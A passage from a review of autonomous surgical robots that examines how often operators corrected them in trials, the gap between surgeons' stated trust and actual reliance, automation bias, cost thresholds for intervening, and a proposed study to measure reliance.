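With *f* = 0.31, this is about 5%, so we can't confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly a third, though the true rate may be far lower. The variety of conditions is somewhat reassuring. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot also succeeded when researchers changed its starting position and added blood-like dye, though nothing bled or moved with breathing.

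Here too, "without human intervention" excludes some routine help. The robot paused for people to load new clips and to swap the clip applier for the cutter. Excluding this help seems fair, because nurses normally do the same for surgeons.

The two models communicate in plain language, so a person can correct the robot by speaking to it. The developers also want these corrections to help the robot improve over time. A spoken correction is an intervention but not a takeover, since the robot still makes the movement. Correcting the robot this way could appeal to surgeons who want to influence a step without doing it themselves.

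The eight successful operations involved no human corrections, so they don't show how often surgeons would use spoken corrections or how well these would work. Speech is also too slow for urgent corrections. A surgeon can say "move left a little" while a gripper approaches the gallbladder, but needs a button to stop a blade that is closing on the wrong tube.

### A camera that works for a whole operation

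Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) extended autonomy from single steps to a job that lasts the whole operation. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, software controlled the camera throughout kidney removals in live pigs. The software worked with surgeons of different experience levels and gave a steadier, better-composed picture than a human assistant.

Most of the automatic cameras tested on the bench only follow the instruments. Gao and colleagues' software also identifies the stage of the operation and what the instruments are doing to which tissue. It combines this information with a model of surgeons' attention based on eye-tracking to estimate what the surgeon wants to see. Explicit rules determine how the camera moves, so engineers can trace each movement back to what the software detected. Gao and colleagues argue that surgeons hesitate when they can't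 anticipate what an automatic assistant will do. If they are right, a predictable camera should also need fewer corrections.

In tests, the software recognised the stage of the operation with 93.5% accuracy. It did worst during idle periods, correctly identifying only 74% of them. When blood or smoke covers the view and the surgeon pauses, the software may classify the pause as continued work. Gao and colleagues think this hardly matters, because nothing critical happens while the surgeon is idle. But a surgeon who has stopped because of blood may need a different view to find the source, and seems likely to take the camera back then.

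Senior urologists in Milan rated the automatic camera poorly, which suggests that a better picture doesn't guarantee that surgeons will rely on the camera more. For whole operations, it would be more useful to know how often each surgeon overrode the camera, at which stage, and whether senior surgeons did so more often than juniors.

### Who stepped in, and why

The table compares the trials that reported how much the robot did without correction.

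| Trial | Tissue | Done without correction | Reasons for correction | Other human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2016 | Bowel, open surgery | 58% of stitches | Adjusting the robot's position, handling thread | Placing markers, monitoring each step |
| Saeidi and colleagues, plastic | Synthetic bowel | 83% of stitches | Planning errors, shallow stitches, difficult corners | Choosing plans, clearing thread |
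| Saeidi and colleagues, live | Pig bowel, keyhole surgery | 66% of stitches | The same, plus swelling, gas leaks and tissue movement | The same, plus approving each needle firing |
| Kam and colleagues | Synthetic vaginal cuff | 97.7% of stitches | Folded tissue edge | Approving each step |
| Haworth and colleagues | Pig arteries outside the body | 90% of stitches | Missed stitches, vessel edges not found | Pulling, cutting and tying thread, reconnecting the arm |
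| Kim and colleagues | Pig gallbladders outside the body | 8 of 8 operations | None | Loading clips, changing tools |

Operators corrected the robot only for technical reasons. It had missed, was about to miss or couldn't continue, and in several trials the procedure then required a person to act. No operator stepped in because they preferred to place a particular stitch by hand. After a miss, Saeidi and colleagues' operators adjusted the robot's position and let it sew again instead of taking over the suturing.

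The counts are also limited by who supervised the robots. Strickland writes that the researchers themselves helped STAR in 2016. Saeidi and colleagues mention only "the operator", who was very probably a member of the team. Surgeons were involved, but the papers describe them preparing the pigs' bowel and sewing joins for comparison. The counts therefore mostly measure how much help the robots needed from people who knew them well, rather than how far an independent surgeon would trust them.

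Outside surgeons might intervene more or less often than a robot's developers. They might intervene more because they would be less familiar with the robot's normal movements. Developers also have a reason to let the robot continue, because every correction lowers the percentage they can publish. But developers know where their robot tends to fail, and outsiders might intervene too little because they miss those failures. For example, an outsider watching the flat picture that STAR's operator used might not notice that the jaw held only one layer of bowel.

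Researchers could separate these effects by having developers and outside surgeons supervise the same robot on similar specimens. If both groups corrected the same bad stitches but the surgeons also stopped many good ones, the extra stops would probably reflect caution or unfamiliarity. If the surgeons missed bad stitches that the developers caught, the main problem would be insufficient training.

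### Interventions in operations on patients

Robots already mill bone, harvest hair follicles, remove prostate tissue and hold cameras during surgery. Clinical studies of these robots may record how often surgeons corrected them, switched them off or abandoned them. Those counts would be better evidence of reliance than the counts from animal and laboratory studies, because surgeons in the clinical studies could usually have done the work another way.

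A single abandonment rate would still need to be broken down by cause. Suppose a hospital plans 200 robotic knee replacements (these numbers are invented). In 20 of them, the surgeon decides beforehand to cut the bone by hand. In 9 of the remaining 180, the robot loses track of the bone and can't continue. In another 3, the robot is working normally, but the surgeon dislikes the cut and takes over. The abandonment rate is 12 out of 180, or 6.7%, and three quarters of those cases are due to technical failure. The rate excludes the 20 operations done by hand from the start, although they may contain most of the evidence about surgeons' preferences.

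Even those 20 decisions might have little to do with trust. The robot could have been in use elsewhere, or the patient's knee could have been unsuitable. The hospital would have to record the surgeon's reason at the time, because a surgeon asked months later may not remember whether the robot was failing or only looked as if it might fail.

The surgeons in clinical studies are also a selected group. A hospital that has bought a bone-cutting robot probably employs surgeons who wanted one, and surgeons who dislike it may stop using it before a study begins. A low takeover rate among the remaining users would therefore overstate how willing surgeons in general are to rely on the robot.

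Results from operations on bone or hair may not apply to soft organs. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, breathing movements and the nearby largest blood vessels will probably delay autonomy in chest surgery. A surgeon who never interrupts a robot milling a clamped knee might still interrupt the same company's robot several times while it sews bowel.

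## Comparing what people say with what they do

The people surveyed about autonomous robots weren't the ones who supervised STAR or SRT-H, so comparing the two sets of results can't show whether people act on their stated opinions. That would require recording attitudes and behaviour in the same people, and nobody seems to have published such a study of surgeons supervising an autonomous robot. Even the finding that more neurosurgical staff approved of a robotic arm placing screws than would be comfortable beside it is a comparison of two opinions. The closest evidence is about AI that gives advice, robot-assisted spine surgery, and automation outside medicine.

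### Confident surgeons who have never used AI in an operation

Badaloni and colleagues surveyed 53 people (32 consultants, 12 trainees or fellows and 9 residents). Forty (75.5%) were confident about relying on clinically validated AI tools during surgery, but 42 (79.2%) had never used such tools in an operation.

Of the 53 respondents, 40 were confident and 42 had never used AI, so at least 29 must have been confident non-users. Only 13 respondents were neutral or lacked confidence. Even if none of them had used AI, they would make up less than a third of the 42 non-users, so distrust can't explain most of the gap between confidence and use.

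Lack of access is a more likely explanation. The share of people who use a tool is

share who use it = share with access × share of those with access who choose it

In this survey, 11 of 53 respondents (21%) had used AI in surgery, even if only rarely. Hypothetically, the same figure would result if a quarter of respondents had access and 83% of those used it, or if everyone had access and 21% used it. Most surgeons with access would be acting on their confidence in the first case but not in the second. Asking whether respondents' hospitals have such a tool would help to distinguish between the two.

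Badaloni and colleagues also favour access as the explanation, partly because similar shares of novices, intermediates and experts (76% to 82%) had never used AI. This is weak support because each group had only 15 to 21 members. The wording of the question also matters, because a surgeon can be confident in validated tools and still sensibly refuse an unvalidated one.

The 75.5% figure may be too high for surgeons in general because recruitment began at a hands-on course in keyhole surgery, which probably attracts people who like new technology. Being confident in guidance software is also very different from being willing to let a robot suture.

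### Comfortable patients who didn't look for a robot

In the survey by Watkins and colleagues, 65 of 116 spine patients (56%) were somewhat or very comfortable with robotics in surgery. When asked whether they had actively sought a surgeon who used robotics, only 6 of the 94 who answered yes or no (6.4%) said yes. The other 22 patients chose "not applicable".

Many patients had no opportunity to act on their opinion. Only 55 of the 101 surveyed at a first consultation had heard of robotic spine surgery, and the hospital didn't publicise it during the study. Patients could also be comfortable with a robot without preferring one. When they were asked to choose between otherwise identical operations by surgeons they trusted, 73% had no preference and 18 people (16%) preferred the robot. The gap to explain is therefore between 18 and 6, not between 65 and 6.

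Fifteen of the patients had already had robot-assisted surgery. Thirteen of these were comfortable with robotics, but only 1 of the 14 who answered yes or no had sought it out, and 3 weren't sure whether a robot had been used. Treating the operation itself as a sign of reliance would have meant counting all 15. A measure of behaviour has to capture the person's own decision, and patients often leave this one to the surgeon, as many of those Wu and colleagues interviewed said they would.

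### Surgeons who accept wrong suggestions

People can also rely too much on a machine. Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* and summarised in STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026). Nineteen surgeons judged mock-ups of AI-suggested incisions on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. They accepted 43 of 71 incorrect suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

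The surgeons were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad. Their overall accuracy was 65.4%, which implies that about 160 of the suggestions were correct. On that estimate, a surgeon who accepted every suggestion would have been right 69% of the time. Accepting everything isn't necessarily the better policy, though, because cutting along a wrong line can do far more harm than rejecting a good one.

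Some surgeons might have chosen the same wrong line without any suggestion, so to measure the influence of advice, researchers need to know what people would have decided alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once by themselves and once with AI. They abandoned a correct independent judgement for wrong advice at a rate of 7%. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 60.6% in the incision experiment, but it suggests that much of the acceptance there could have come from surgeons' own misjudgements.

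Accepting suggestions can also be a good habit if the software is usually right. In a study of robotic stomach surgery, AI assistance cut the odds of choosing an unsafe incision line by three quarters (*Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*). If 40% of lines had been unsafe without help (an invented figure), about 14% would have been unsafe with it.

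The 60.6% is not an estimate of how many robot errors surgeons would miss, because judging a suggestion on a screen differs from supervising a moving robot. A surgeon who accepts a suggested cutting line still makes the cut and can change course as the tissue opens. A robot that is sewing continues unless the surgeon intervenes, so the surgeon has to notice a fault while the needle is moving. That could make errors easier to miss, but a moving needle also gives more clues than a still frame, and surgeons have a strong reason to pay attention when the patient is real.

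### How closely trust and reliance match outside surgery

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged the correlations that earlier studies had found between people's stated trust in automation and their reliance on it. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance (0.15²). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55% of the more trusting half would also be in the half that relied more on automation, compared with 50% by chance.

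The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and some came from very small groups. One study with six participants reported correlations of both 0.71 and −0.16. None of the tasks was surgical, so the average can't be taken as an estimate for surgeons, but it is a reason to be wary of using trust ratings to predict reliance.

Trust was more closely related to how much people watched the automation. In the few studies that tracked eye movements, the average correlation was −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. Two surgeons who trust a robot to different degrees might both let it sew, and differ only in how closely they watch the needle.

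Self-confidence helps explain why trust predicts use so poorly. In Patton's experiments, in which people managed a simulated warehouse or identified hostile ships, they used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. A surgeon who rates the robot's suturing at 6 out of 7 and their own at 7 has a good reason to suture by hand. In a questionnaire that covered only the robot, the surgeon's high trust would seem to contradict that choice.

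Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) analysed data from 80 online participants who judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares. Participants answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over 300 pictures, the aid's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%.

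Trust ratings didn't change significantly in either group. But when participants disagreed with the aid, those whose aid had improved became more likely to switch to its answer, while those whose aid had got worse became less likely to. The two trends differed clearly, although neither was significant by itself. Participants may have rejected more advice from a worse aid because more of it looked wrong for the particular picture, without changing their opinion of the aid as a whole. A surgeon could likewise stop more stitches when the robot performs poorly and still give it the same trust rating as before.

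In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that varied how reliable automation was. They found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. If this applies to surgery, a survey of surgeons' trust taken after a robot improves could overstate how much more they will use it.

### Why an intervention doesn't necessarily show distrust

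A surgeon can think highly of a robot and still interrupt it often. In live pigs, for example, STAR's operator corrected about a third of its stitches for technical reasons. Stopping a stitch can also be reasonable even when it looks likely to succeed.

Let *p* be the surgeon's estimate of the chance that the next stitch will be faulty. Let Cn be the cost of a needless intervention, such as lost time, and Cm the cost of a missed error. Letting the robot continue has an average cost of p × Cm. If stepping in always prevents the harm, and costs something only when it was needless, its average cost is (1 − p) × Cn. Intervening is therefore worthwhile when

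p > Cn / (Cn + Cm)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless intervention does 1 unit of harm and a missed error does 50. The surgeon should then intervene whenever the chance of an error is above 1/51, or about 2%. A surgeon who thinks a stitch has a 95% chance of being fine should therefore stop the robot, even though 19 out of 20 such interventions will be needless. If the robot is moving the camera instead, a missed error might do only 2 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 33%. With the same 95% estimate, the surgeon should now let the robot continue.

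The threshold also rises if the surgeon might step in too late to prevent the harm. If stepping in prevents it with probability *e*, the threshold becomes Cn / (Cn + e × Cm). With the original costs, that is about 4% if *e* is 0.5, but 67% if *e* is 0.01, as it might be once a blade has started to close. Surgeons might therefore seldom interrupt a cut even if they don't trust the robot to make it, because interrupting would do little good.

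Drivers in a simulator also took over more when the stakes were higher. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used an automated car that let them watch videos. They drove first in good weather, then in heavy rain, when the car sometimes swerved slightly and half their promised payment was supposedly at risk.

| Measure | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
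| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Here attitude and behaviour changed in the same direction. But the second drive made errors seem both more likely and more serious, so we can't tell how many of the extra takeovers came from lower trust. The same problem arises when a surgeon intervenes more near the main bile duct than near the skin.

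Comparing the costs of needless interventions and missed errors also shows how well someone supervises. Suppose the robot places 100 stitches, 4 of them faulty (these numbers are invented too):

| | Faulty stitches | Good stitches |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor intervenes | 3 | 7 |
| Supervisor lets the robot continue | 1 | 89 |

The supervisor intervenes ten times, catching three of the four faulty stitches (a hit rate of 75%) and interrupting seven of the 96 good ones (a false-alarm rate of 7.3%). Most of the interventions are needless, but if each needless one counts as 1 and each missed fault as 50, as above, the total is 7 × 1 + 1 × 50 = 57, compared with 200 if nobody had intervened. Another supervisor who stops 30 stitches and catches all four faults has a total of only 26. This second supervisor intervenes three times as often and does the better job, but may trust the robot just as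 much.

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such decisions, measures separately how well people distinguish faults from good work. Its measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the person is guessing. The supervisor in the table scores about 2.1. The surgeons in the incision experiment rejected 39% of the wrong suggestions and 23% of the correct ones, which gives a pooled score of about 0.5. This score doesn't measure trust either. It measures skill at spotting errors, whereas trust affects how much evidence of a fault a person needs before stepping in, and so do the costs.

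A useful check can also be mislabelled a "false alarm". *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a study in which surgeons looked for injuries in videos, notes that in a real operation it may be proper to suspect an injury and then inspect the tissue. Pausing the robot for two seconds to look at a stitch is a much smaller intervention than taking over the suturing, so a study should count the two separately.

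### A study that would measure the gap

Researchers could give practising surgeons a robot that sews pig bowel. Before the test, each surgeon would estimate how many of 100 stitches the robot would place properly, both on clean tissue and with blood on the edges, and how many they would place properly themselves. They would also give the success rate the robot would need before they handed over the stitching, and say how much worse a missed fault is than a needless stop. The researchers would use that last answer to calculate each surgeon's threshold for intervening.

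The surgeon would then choose manual or automatic mode before every stitch. Both modes would have to be ready immediately, so that access and set-up time couldn't explain the choice. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes active delegation as a stronger sign of trust than reliance that may be passive. The researchers should still ask about trust separately. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes an earlier experiment that measured trust by how long operators left a robot in each mode. That method can't detect a difference between trust and reliance, because it uses the same number to measure both.

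The robot's reliability would have to vary between blocks of stitches, for example 98%, 90% and 80%. Half the surgeons would start with the most reliable version and half with the least reliable. The order matters because people can be slow to regain trust. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) describes an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators took longer to return to autonomous mode after reliability improved than they had taken to leave it. A surgeon might therefore delegate to the 90% version after using the 98% one, but sew by hand if the 80% version came first.

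Conditions could also vary within a block. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) describes a task in which people could switch a simulated robot between manual and automatic driving at any time. Debris on the route made only the automatic mode inaccurate. In a suturing task, blood could likewise reduce only the robot's accuracy, and a surgeon with calibrated trust would take over the stitches in bloody areas and leave the rest to the robot.

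But if surgeons could always choose, wary ones would mostly sew by hand, and nearly all the supervised stitches would come from surgeons who already trusted the robot. In some blocks, all surgeons should therefore have to use automatic mode, with the right to intervene.

For each intervention, the researchers would record:

- whether the stitch would have been faulty
- whether the surgeon paused the robot, corrected it or took over
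- whether the surgeon acted unprompted, the robot asked for help, or the study's rules required a stop
- the surgeon's reason, given straight after the stitch.

The distinction between prompted and unprompted interventions matters because a supervisor who has to decide when to step in must watch the robot continuously and predict its next move (*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025). A surgeon who answers a request for help doesn't have to do either.

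Whether an interrupted stitch would have been faulty is the hardest thing to record, because nobody sees the stitch finished. The researchers could plan the faults in advance, or save the robot's intended needle path and have experts judge it without knowing whether the surgeon intervened. They would also have to record the faults that surgeons did not stop.

On some stitches, surgeons could mark where they would put the needle before seeing the robot's plan. This would show whether seeing the plan changed their minds, as in Aubreville's experiment. Surgeons shouldn't do this on every stitch, because Holland and colleagues suspect that answering first affects how people regard the advice that follows.

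When errors are rare, researchers need many observations to measure how well surgeons catch them. If 4% of stitches are faulty, a surgeon who supervises 100 stitches has only about four faults to catch, and catching one more or one fewer changes the hit rate by 25 percentage points. Even with 20 faults, a surgeon who catches 15 has a hit rate of 75% with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 89%. Researchers could make the robot fail more often, but surgeons would then probably watch it more closely than they would a good robot in a hospital.

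The results would show which surgeons act as they said they would. A surgeon who demanded a 95% success rate beforehand but keeps choosing automatic mode at 80% is relying on the robot more than they said they would, perhaps because they haven't noticed how often it fails. Another who said 90% was enough but sews by hand at 98% may distrust the robot, or may be faster without it. Their estimates and reasons would help tell these explanations apart.

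Surgeons operating on pig bowel don't fear injuring a patient, and putting their pay at risk would be a poor substitute for that fear. Researchers could reasonably repeat the study in real operations with camera control, the least risky subtask to delegate. The same surgeons could answer the questions beforehand, and the robot could log every time they took control.
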